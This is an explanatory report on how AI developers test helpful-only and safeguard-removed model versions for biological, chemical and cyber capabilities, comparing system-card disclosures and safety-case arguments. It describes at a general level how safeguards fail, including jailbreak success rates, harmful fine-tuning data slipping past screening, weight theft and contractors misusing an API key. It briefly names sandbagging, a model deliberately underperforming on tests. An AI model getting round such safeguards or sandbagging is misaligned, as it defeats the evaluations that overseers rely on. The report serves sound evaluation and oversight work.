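# Developers' claims to have safety-tested helpful-only and safeguard-removed versions of their models

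## What is a helpful-only model, and which versions of a model get tested?

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI language model that its developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build these versions for research and testing, mainly to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. The tests help them estimate what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. They report the results in a system card, which they publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

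System cards also contain other terms for a model with something removed, such as "pre-mitigation", "without safeguards" and "without system-level safeguards". These terms sound alike but can refer to quite different things. To tell them apart, readers need to know something about how a developer makes a chatbot and where its protections are.

### How a model acquires its skills and its refusals

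Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts text well across an enormous collection of documents. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that collection combined public internet pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not consistently answer or refuse questions.

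Instruction training teaches a language model to answer requests. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Anthropic researchers applied in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained with the preference model's scores as its reward. Newer models also learn problem-solving skills at this stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the company's models to reason at length before they answer, try different strategies and notice their own mistakes.

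Refusal training, which Anthropic calls harmlessness training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests and can use the same methods. For the 2022 work, crowdworkers wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and labelled which of two responses was more harmful. What the model learns this way is stored in its weights, mixed in with everything else it has learned, so any copy of the weights includes it.

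System-level safeguards are separate from the model's weights. OpenAI runs a fast classifier on GPT-6 Astra's conversations to pick out those touching on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model that reads those conversations and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI also bans accounts. Anthropic described a different arrangement for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, in which an older Claude model answers instead when a classifier is triggered in the company's apps. A developer can switch such systems off in an afternoon without changing the model, but to get a model without trained refusals, it has to change the weights or use a version that was never trained to refuse.

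A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how well a model performs on tasks that would matter to an attacker. OpenAI, for example, uses a set of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers several statements, and the model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%, while the 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%.

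Developers compare such scores with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards under a company's safety framework. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI's corresponding levels are High, for helping novices with known threats, and Critical, for helping experts with new ones.

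### The versions a developer may test

Readers need to know which version of a model produced a score to interpret it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, states in its glossary that one "model" may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or mitigations. For risk assessment, the term covers the most advanced versions, those same versions with limited or no safety mitigations, and the versions in wide use.

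In practice a developer chooses among five kinds.

| Version | Refusal training | System-level safeguards | How the developer gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released product | Present | On | This is what customers use |
| Released weights alone | Present | Off | Switches off classifiers and monitoring |
| Helpful-only version | Absent or undone | Usually off | Leaves refusal training out, or reverses it |
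| Version fine-tuned for a dangerous domain | Usually undone | Off | Trains the model further on tasks from that domain |
| Earlier snapshot of any of these | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Saves a copy of the weights partway through training |

"Safeguard-removed version" is a convenient general term for anything that lacks refusal training, system-level safeguards or both, provided the writer then specifies which.

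Fine-tuning for a dangerous domain goes further than making a model helpful-only, because it tries to make the model more skilled as well as stop it from refusing. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning (MFT) and did it to its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. MFT is an extreme form of elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance on a test. Elicitation more often consists of careful prompting and good tools.

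A helpful-only version can also be a snapshot, or checkpoint, from earlier in training, so it can differ from the released model in two ways. The specialists who probed Mythos 5.1 for help with weapons generally used such a snapshot, which Anthropic calls representative. It lacked the final model's refusals and whatever else the final model learned afterwards.

Outside testers may receive several versions of the same model. SecureBio had a helpful-only checkpoint of GPT-6 Astra, an ordinary pre-release checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards on. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the European code as requiring developers who sign it to give independent evaluators adequate access, which can include the versions with the fewest safety mitigations.

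### Three ways to make a model that does not refuse

The simplest way to get a helpful-only model is to save a copy of the model before refusal training starts. *Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic paper, shows how such a model can arise as an intermediate step. The researchers wanted to develop a harmless assistant from a purely helpful one, so they first trained assistants on helpfulness feedback alone. A copy saved at that point is a helpful-only model.

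Developers can instead train the two versions separately, so that neither is derived from the other. In the same line of work, the researchers trained one type of model on helpfulness data only and another, labelled "HH", on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. They could do this cleanly because they had collected the two datasets separately. In the earlier of the two papers, they found the purely helpful models far easier to persuade to give harmful answers, while the HH models remained very helpful and did much less harm. This method requires a second training run, which is expensive for a frontier model.

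A developer can also start from a model that already refuses and train the refusals away. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes its helpful-only variants as models with their "behavioral harmlessness safeguards trained away". This method lets the developer start late in training, when the model already has most of its skill, but some of the safeguards' effects may remain. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks.

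Developers often have no snapshot of the model from before refusal training that they could test instead. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that developers may train a model for several objectives together, including refusal. For example, if each round of reinforcement learning mixes programming problems, science questions and requests that the model should decline, every snapshot from that stage has learned a little of each. A snapshot early enough to be free of refusals would also lack much of the skill that the developer wants to measure. In such cases, Bowen and colleagues write, the developer has to make a helpful-only model specifically for the evaluation.

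Safety training may even begin during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models whose safety interventions began at different points in pretraining, and finds that starting earlier made models more willing to comply with harmless requests. That gives developers a reason to start early, but those who do may have no capable snapshot that is free of safety training. OpenAI also describes alignment work on GPT-6 Astra that runs from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, though it is hard to judge from the description how much of that work affects refusals.

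### From "low-refusal" to "helpful-only"

Each company developed its own vocabulary. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers wrote of "helpful" models. For the dangerous-capability tests of Claude 3 and 3.5, the company used the term "low-refusal", and Bowen and colleagues complained that it never made clear how low the refusal rate was. Meta reported cybersecurity tests of its Llama models "without guardrails", but those models still refused some requests, so evidently some guardrail remained. OpenAI used "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" for versions of its o1 model before and after it had applied safeguards.

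Bowen and colleagues wanted the whole industry to use the term "pre-mitigation" strictly, for a model that has no safety mitigations and refuses nothing. Their definition of refusal covers refusals that a model learns in training and those that a separate classifier imposes, so a pre-mitigation model in their sense has neither. They acknowledge as a drawback that the term suggests a moment in time that may never have existed. By 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were writing "helpful-only", although OpenAI's card also contains the label "bio-railfree" for the checkpoints that SecureBio tested.

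"Helpful-only" describes how a developer trained a model, whereas the strict definition of "pre-mitigation" describes how the model behaves. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refuses requests, so it is helpful-only but doesn't quite meet the strict definition of pre-mitigation.

### When "no safeguards" still leaves refusal training

Anthropic's September 2026 card covers one set of weights in two configurations. Fable 5.1, for general use, has classifiers that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those blocks in Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted customers. The company mentions a helpful-only version in the introduction "which does not include any safeguards", and in the next paragraph describes Mythos 5.1 as a model that "has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities". A reader could reasonably conclude that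 Mythos 5.1 is the helpful-only version.

That conclusion would be wrong, because Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so any refusal training in one is also in the other. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. On the automated tests about known biological weapons, refusals risked lowering the scores, so Anthropic took several scores from the separate helpful-only snapshot. It would not have needed to if Mythos 5.1 were already free of refusals. Most likely, "safeguards" means refusal training in the sentence about the helpful-only version and classifiers in the sentence about Mythos. Even then, the second sentence can apply only to Mythos as Anthropic tested it, since the version for customers has "more permissive safeguards" rather than none, according to the executive summary.

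This looseness can mislead readers about which model produced a score. Anthropic introduces its summary of catastrophic-risk findings with a note saying that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says that some of the biology results came from the earlier helpful-only snapshot. The more detailed statement is presumably correct, but a reader who stopped at the note would attribute those results to the wrong model.

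OpenAI's wording for GPT-6 Astra is more exact but still easy to misread. The company says it ran its main safety tests on the model "without system-level safeguards" to check the model's underlying behaviour. The score is the share of responses and actions that stay within OpenAI's policies. These tests measure whether refusal training works without a classifier to catch what it misses, so a helpful-only version would be useless for them. It would also be useless for OpenAI's tests against jailbreaks, which are prompts that people design to get around refusal training, because those tests target the refusal training with the production classifiers off.

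OpenAI handles refusals in two other ways when it tests biological capability. For some tests relevant to its Critical threshold, it reports results from a helpful-only version. For the tests relevant to its High threshold, it uses the ordinary model and counts every refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper bound. This adjustment can determine whether a model exceeds the test's benchmark. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, where the benchmark was the experts' consensus score of 80%, Astra scored 63.33% before the adjustment and 90.00% after it.

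SecureBio also corrected some of its own Astra scores for refusals, but it dropped the refused questions and calculated the percentage correct among the rest. That method would give roughly 86% instead of 90% on OpenAI's 60 questions. Neither figure comes from a helpful-only model, and neither can show how Astra would have answered the questions it refused.

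## Why test a version that does not refuse?

If an evaluator marks refusals as wrong answers, a model's score depends on both how often it attempts a task and how often it succeeds when it does. Suppose a model could solve 80% of the tasks in a test of dangerous chemistry but refuses 75% of them. If it is as likely to refuse an easy task as a hard one, it attempts 25 of every 100 tasks and solves 20, for a score of 20%. A developer whose capability threshold corresponds to a score of 50% would conclude that the model is well below the threshold, when its real ability is 30 points above it.

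Correcting the score afterwards is difficult. Dropping the refused tasks, as SecureBio did with some of its GPT-6 Astra scores, gives 20 out of 25, or 80%, which is right here only because the example assumes that refusals are unrelated to difficulty. Refusal training targets the questions that look most dangerous, and those may be harder or easier than the rest. Without the assumption, the evaluator knows only that the model solved 20 tasks, failed five and declined 75, so its ability could be anywhere from 20% to 95%. OpenAI's method of counting refusals as correct gives 95%, but a model that refused 75 tasks and failed the other 25 would score 75% by that method and exceed the threshold. A helpful-only version answers nearly every task, so the evaluator can mark its answers instead of making assumptions about refusals.

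An evaluator also can't learn much about a model's ability from its refusals. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological risks. It measured each model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to persistent questioning, and how usable its harmful answers were when it complied, and found only weak to moderate correlations among the three (0.33 to 0.56). Models that resisted well did not give less usable answers when they did comply. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), an audit of 32 models in biology, reports that ability correlated strongly (0.82) with the rate of functionally harmful output and could be used to rank models that refusal rates could not separate. A model can therefore become more dangerous with no change in its refusals, which a developer who tracked only refusals would miss.

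Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of its specific capabilities.

### How people get past safeguards

If safeguards never failed, the ability behind them would matter much less. They do fail, and in several ways.

Jailbreaks are the most familiar way to get around a model's refusals. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that many widely known jailbreaks work on most current models, unless classifiers also protect those models. It worries most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many questions, because it expects a non-expert to need help over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026 it was 6.2%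 for biological weapons on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for chemical weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Those rates are low, but an attacker can keep trying, and if every attempt had an independent 6.2% chance, eleven attempts would give better than even odds. In practice, attempts resemble one another and developers ban accounts, so the attacker's real odds are probably worse.

Some developers also sell fine-tuning services that let customers train a closed model on their own data. Developers usually screen that data, but Bowen and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers got harmful training data past the screening and restored unsafe behaviour. When they wrote, Google's Vertex AI service let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models with no restrictions on the data. Anthropic filters customers' training data and then automatically checks that the model still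 refuses harmful requests, though it switches these protections off in a few cases it considers especially low-risk.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the developer's classifiers and account bans, and can then train the model not to refuse. Anthropic believes that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its more capable models, but it explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a company can end the risk from its customers by withdrawing a product, but the risk of theft begins when the weights exist and continues after everyone has stopped using them.

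Finally, developers deliberately give some people access with fewer safeguards. As of February 2026, Anthropic had granted one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its real-time classifiers. It had also exempted government users with security clearances and a few hundred other users. Safeguards can also be missing by accident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and outside vendors had vetted them, often loosely. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with one of its own models, and staff who read the suspicious ones found no clearly concerning misuse. The contractors had one fewer safeguard to get past, though they did not necessarily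 have anything like a helpful-only model.

A developer can't predict which of these routes an attacker will take, so it can test a helpful-only version as a stand-in for all of them. That version approximates what a person would have after getting past every safeguard. But Anthropic's limited testing suggests that many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, often much worse, so a helpful-only score probably exaggerates what most jailbreakers could get. Someone who stole the weights, however, could do better than the helpful-only version by training the model on dangerous tasks.

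### Combining ability and refusal

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argued in March 2025 that companies should report tests of both versions, because each test provides information that the other does not. They described four possible combinations of results.

| Dangerous ability before mitigations | Refusal of dangerous requests after mitigations | Implication for deployment |
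|---|---|---|
| Not found | Strong | Probably safe to offer through an API and to release as open weights |
| Not found | Weak | May be safe to deploy, but the developer needs better mitigations before it builds a more capable model |
| Found | Strong | May be safe through a restricted API; the developer should keep the weights secret, guard against theft and have highly reliable safeguards before it offers fine-tuning |
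| Found | Weak | Unsafe to deploy in any form until the developer has strengthened the safeguards |

A developer that tests only refusals, and finds them strong, cannot tell whether publishing the weights would be safe. If it tests only ability, and finds a dangerous level of it, it knows to keep the weights secret but not whether it can safely sell access. The table is simplified. Failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it, and a model that refuses plain requests may still be easy to jailbreak, which is why Bowen and colleagues also want companies to test how easily an attacker can get around the mitigations.

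When Bowen and colleagues reviewed what six developers had published, they found that few had reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI came closest, with detailed comparisons of its o1 model before and after mitigations. Anthropic reported whether its "low-refusal" models had crossed particular thresholds, but gave no results for the versions that customers used. Google tested only the version of Gemini 1.5 with mitigations, and said that it refused more often than its predecessors without giving a rate. Meta's entire public account of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear testing for Llama 3.1 was one sentence, which reported no "meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Readers could not tell which version Meta had tested. Alibaba published a brief test of whether Qwen-2 complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, and DeepSeek's document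 for its V3 model contained no safety evaluation.

Independent evaluators also worked mainly with the versions that refuse, so they could not fill the gap. METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute had studied leading models largely through ordinary API access. That has at least partly changed. When SecureBio assessed two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI disabled the API's biological content filter for the whole week of testing.

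Bowen and colleagues wanted companies, at a minimum, to state publicly which thresholds a model had crossed. Companies could give the full methods and results confidentially to government institutes, which would also get access to the pre-mitigation models and could check the claims themselves.

### A case study from 2025

To show how the four combinations would work in practice, Bowen and colleagues applied them to four models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they had to measure ability indirectly.

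One study tested four models on WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. Its designers chose questions that test knowledge useful for weapons but look harmless enough not to trigger refusals. The models almost never refused to answer them. Testing an ordinary public model could therefore show roughly how much chemistry a version without refusals would know.

For the second measurement, they needed questions that a model should refuse. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the multiple-choice questions as open-ended requests that an attacker might type, such as what to use to create an odourless poison. They ran these through Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, and kept only the 39 it labelled unsafe. They used StrongREJECT, an automated grader, to judge whether each model had complied.

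| Model | Accuracy on WMDP-Chem | Compliance with dangerous requests | If 60% accuracy is the limit | If 80% accuracy is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Dangerous ability, strong refusal | Acceptable ability, strong refusal |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Dangerous ability, weak refusal | Acceptable ability, weak refusal |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Acceptable ability, strong refusal | Acceptable ability, strong refusal |
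| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Acceptable ability, strong refusal | Acceptable ability, strong refusal |

OpenAI's two models, o1 and GPT-4o, knew about the same amount of chemistry. With a limit of 60%, Bowen and colleagues nevertheless concluded that o1 might be safe behind an API if OpenAI protected the weights and prevented malicious fine-tuning, whereas GPT-4o needed stronger mitigations before any deployment. Under the same limit, Claude and Gemini might have been safe even with public weights. With a limit of 80%, all four models would have been suitable for deployment, but GPT-4o's weak refusals would have been a warning about OpenAI's next, more capable model.

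Bowen and colleagues present these as illustrations and say the numbers are not definitive. That caution is justified, because they chose both limits for the sake of argument, and the verdict on o1 and GPT-4o depends on which limit is used. With only 39 dangerous requests, a compliance rate of 10–15% means about four to six answers. They also acknowledge that an ideal test would have used real pre-mitigation models.

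The multiple-choice proxy is also limited because it measures some knowledge but shows little about whether a model could guide someone through a project. Bowen and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound on what a pre-mitigation model could do, which is reasonable for performance on the same test. But picking the right answer from four options is easier than producing it without them, and Jin and colleagues, who measure hazardous knowledge in a similar way, regard such a score as an upper bound on what a model could recall without seeing the options.

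The figures are out of date. All four models date from 2024, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that newer systems score close to perfect on most of the published multiple-choice benchmarks in the neighbouring field of biological risk. Once every strong model does well on a test, developers can no longer use it to support a claim that any of them is incapable.

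### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer can justify releasing a model with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates the main types of argument with a diamond that may be safe from a robber because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or would not steal it (trustworthiness). For misuse by humans, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reduces the options to two. The developer shows either that the model lacks the ability to cause harm or that its mitigations have withstood determined attempts to break them.

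An inability argument has to hold even with every restriction removed. In the version *Safety Cases* describes, a red team (people the developer asks to think and act like attackers) first works out what someone could do with an unrestricted copy of the model. It then designs "proxy tasks", which are safer exercises that any model capable of the dangerous task could also do. The developer checks that the model fails these tasks, including after fine-tuning on demonstrations of them. A test on a model that refuses cannot support this argument. The 20% score in the chemistry example is good evidence that the model usually declines, but almost no evidence of what it cannot do.

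Anthropic's trials of how much Claude helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon are an example of suitable evidence. Participants had two days to draft a plan. One group had only the internet, and another had Claude "with safeguards removed". Consultants from Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%. People using Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, or 1.7 times as much, and people using the stronger Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Both were below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times, but Anthropic was comfortable ruling out the need for its stronger protections only for Sonnet 4. That seems sensible, because the reported uncertainty of 13 points either way on the Opus score means the true figure could be above the threshold. If the participants had used a version that refused most of their questions, both models might have looked harmless.

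Writers on safety cases do not always distinguish a model's inability to cause harm from its refusal to do so. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, classes as "intrinsic" both the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies it and the claim that training makes the system refuse. Only the first claim would still hold if an attacker fine-tuned the model. So for this purpose, refusal training counts as a safeguard, even though it is part of the model.

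If a helpful-only version shows dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards hold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written in collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute, works through such an argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer first estimates how much harm novices would cause without the assistant, and then how much they would cause with a helpful-only version. Next, it works out how far the safeguards reduce the second figure. The harm that remains above the first figure is the risk of releasing the product.

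The third step needs a separate experiment. A red team tries to get the protected assistant to answer a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how many requests each member has got answered after a given amount of time. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the helpful-only version would give. It then asks whether the time lost to jailbreaking would deter an attacker prepared to spend, say, a few weeks on the project. The helpful-only version is both the starting point for the risk estimate and the standard for grading jailbroken answers, so a developer that relies on safeguards still needs to test the model without them as well as with them.

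A control argument also needs an assumption that no test of the product can check. The example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* assumes that nobody will steal the system's weights or modify it to unlock its dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of models able to help with known biological or chemical weapons argue that neither use of the product nor theft of the weights would make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will meet it alone.

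A developer can use both arguments for the same model. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help with known weapons, so it released the model in September 2026 with safeguards against such help. For new weapons, Anthropic relies on the inability argument, saying that Opus 5.5 still has several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. As models improve, developers can use the inability argument for fewer dangers. *Safety Cases* rates capability tests as strong evidence that a developer can gather now, but as weak on scalability, meaning that they no longer support the inability argument once models are powerful enough to pass them.

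### Objections

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should run both kinds of test even if one sound safety case is enough to justify a release, because evaluations should also inform strategy. Refusal tests on a weak model show whether the company's methods will be ready for a strong one, and ability tests on a well-protected model help people prepare for its protections failing. This is a good reason to run both, but it still means that a developer with a convincing argument that its present model lacks dangerous abilities has already shown that the model is safe from misuse. A developer that relies on refusals has a much weaker case for running only one kind of test, because refusals stop working once someone removes them, whereas inability protects against thieves and insiders as well as customers. A developer with a strong model therefore still needs to test its abilities, even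 if one with a weak model may be able to skip the refusal tests.

A more practical worry is that a helpful-only version is itself dangerous to keep. Bowen and colleagues accept that making one outside the normal training process may add security risks, but say companies can manage them with robust security and restricted access. How much danger the extra copy adds depends on who gets it. Someone able to steal weights from a leading developer could probably train the refusals out of the ordinary version too, so the helpful-only copy would mainly save them time. It would add much more danger in the hands of someone who can use a model but can't get its weights. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable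 models, which was exposed for about two weeks with no biological classifiers blocking its answers. The contractors took no weights, but if the same key had given access to a helpful-only version, they would not have met refusals either. Bowen and colleagues' reply is right in principle, but it assumes a standard of internal security that developers have not always met.

A helpful-only score describes a model that no customer can buy, and a product's actual risk depends on its safeguards. Jin and colleagues say that knowledge alone overstates risk, because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them. In the chemistry example, 20% is a fair description of what someone gets by simply asking, and the 80% is not a forecast of harm. The 80% is useful for deciding how good the safeguards have to be, and it stays valid for longer than the 20%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity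 Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tracks how models respond to biological requests and finds that scores change from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers keep altering their system-level safeguards. Adjusting a classifier does not change the model's weights, and a stolen copy would keep the ability it had when it was stolen.

The most serious objection is that even a helpful-only test shows only what evaluators managed to get out of a model, and better prompts or tools might get more. Bowen and colleagues agree, and advise policymakers to treat results as lower bounds and leave a safety margin. But outsiders seldom know how wide that margin should be. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared documents for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini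 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard called STREAM. The standard asks developers to state which safeguards were active during a test and how they tried to elicit the model's best performance. None of the three documents gave full details of this elicitation.

Calling a helpful-only test a "worst case" slightly overstates what it measures, because the test assumes the worst about the safeguards but not about the attacker's skill at using the model. A high score is conclusive because the model has done the tasks, but a low score may reflect too little effort by the testers, a few leftover refusals, or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model.

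## What do developers say they tested?

To judge a helpful-only score, a reader needs to know which version of the model produced it, on what test, at what point in training, how often that version still refused, and how it compared with the released model. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 system cards give some of these facts for some tests. A 2025 survey by Bowen and colleagues found that these two companies had disclosed more about such versions than Google, Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek, so their cards are a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

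In the table, "not stated" means the developer reports the test but leaves out that detail. "None run" means the developer says it did not do the test.

| Test | Version | Snapshot | Remaining refusals | Comparison with the released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5: automated biology tests | Ordinary and helpful-only | Several | Not stated | Not stated; only the highest score appears |
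| Claude Opus 5: expert red teaming and uplift trials | None run | – | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1: expert red teaming | "Generally" helpful-only | Earlier | Occasional; no rate | Similar weaknesses; no figures |
| Claude Mythos 5.1: automated tests on known biological weapons | Helpful-only for several scores; which ones not stated | Earlier, for those scores | Occasional; no rate | Not stated |
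| Claude Mythos 5.1: automated tests on new biological weapons | Ordinary | Final | Not stated | Same weights |
| Claude Mythos 5.1: cybersecurity tests | Ordinary, classifiers off | Final | Refusal training still present | Fable 5.1 expected to perform like the older Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1: influence campaigns | Helpful-only | Unclear | Not stated | Released version refused the tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra: SecureBio's biology tests | Helpful-only, ordinary, and two with safeguards on | Pre-release, for the ordinary version | Refused questions dropped from some scores | Versions with safeguards tested alongside |

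### Taking the highest score

Claude Opus 5 came out in the summer of 2026, between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran five automated biology tests on several snapshots of it and on a helpful-only version, then published the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case. The helpful-only version's score would replace the ordinary model's if refusals had lowered it, and a later snapshot could make up for any late training the helpful-only version lacked. Picking the highest of several noisy results also raises the estimate, which makes it more cautious.

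However, the scores may not all come from the same version of the model. On two long virology tasks, which require a model to work out how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. A reader can't tell which version scored 0.802 or whether the version customers use would also have scored above 0.80, and no one outside the company can work out how much refusal training lowered the scores.

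Anthropic says it ran no expert red teaming for Opus 5 and no uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with a model's help than without it. It says these expensive tests were unnecessary because Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5. But Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated tests. Anthropic judged it the weaker model on other evidence, including its tendency to check its own work unproductively. Uplift trials would have been a good way to test that judgement.

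Anthropic also did no dedicated red teaming for chemical weapons, and the five automated tests all concern biology. The company therefore reports no chemical test of Opus 5 to support its finding that the model falls below CB-2, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. For chemical risks, it instead cites monitoring and classifiers that block the most dangerous content. Anthropic says all this outright, so readers don't have to guess whether it collected evidence on chemical weapons and kept it private.

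### Tracing the biology scores of Mythos 5.1

In the introduction to the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. That exception allows for the biology scores it took from the earlier helpful-only snapshot, but in the summary of catastrophic risks, Anthropic attributes every result to the final snapshot. A reader therefore has to check which snapshot Anthropic used for each test.

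In the card's human tests, experts in biology and chemistry tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model, then rated its help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic says that participants "generally" used the earlier helpful-only snapshot, so some may have used another version. Because the chemists disagreed so sharply, it would help to know whether they all rated the same model.

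The results of the automated tests on known weapons are harder to trace to a particular snapshot, because Anthropic does not label them individually. These tests are the two virology tasks, SecureBio's virology questions, and a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past the screening of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the virology tasks. If the 0.81 came from the ordinary model, refusals may have lowered it, and the model's real ability could be well above the 0.80 mark. If it came from the helpful-only snapshot, refusals are much less likely to have lowered it, though the final model might do better because of its later training.

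Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on SecureBio's questions. The gap of about two points between this and GPT-6 Astra's 55.78% would mean little even if both companies had used the same kind of version. Anthropic recently updated its software for the test, and the update alone reversed the order of two of its own models. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 under the old software and trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 under the new. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

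The DNA test results could mislead a reader much more seriously, because they make Mythos 5.1, the newer model, look far less capable than Opus 5. Anthropic reported viable designs for seven of ten pathogens in the Opus 5 card, and reported in the Mythos 5.1 card that the model had met all the grading criteria for one of ten. But the Opus 5 result is the best from several versions, while the Mythos 5.1 result comes from a version that Anthropic does not name. The company also describes success in different terms in the two cards.

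The definition of a "high concern" result also changed. For Opus 5, it meant evading every screening method for at least one pathogen. For Mythos 5.1, it meant meeting every criterion on every method for all ten pathogens, a much stricter standard. Anthropic does not mention the change where it reports the result. It says it increasingly doubts whether the test predicts real biological success and plans to drop it from future cards.

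Anthropic ran the automated tests relating to new weapons on the final version of Mythos 5.1. It developed the two tests with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. In one, the model studies RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones that should score highly. In the other, it predicts which altered virus shells will assemble correctly. Both look like ordinary laboratory research, which is probably why refusals were not a problem. Dyno had already given the RNA test to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matched the best of them. These are the biology results that a reader can confidently attribute to the weights Anthropic released.

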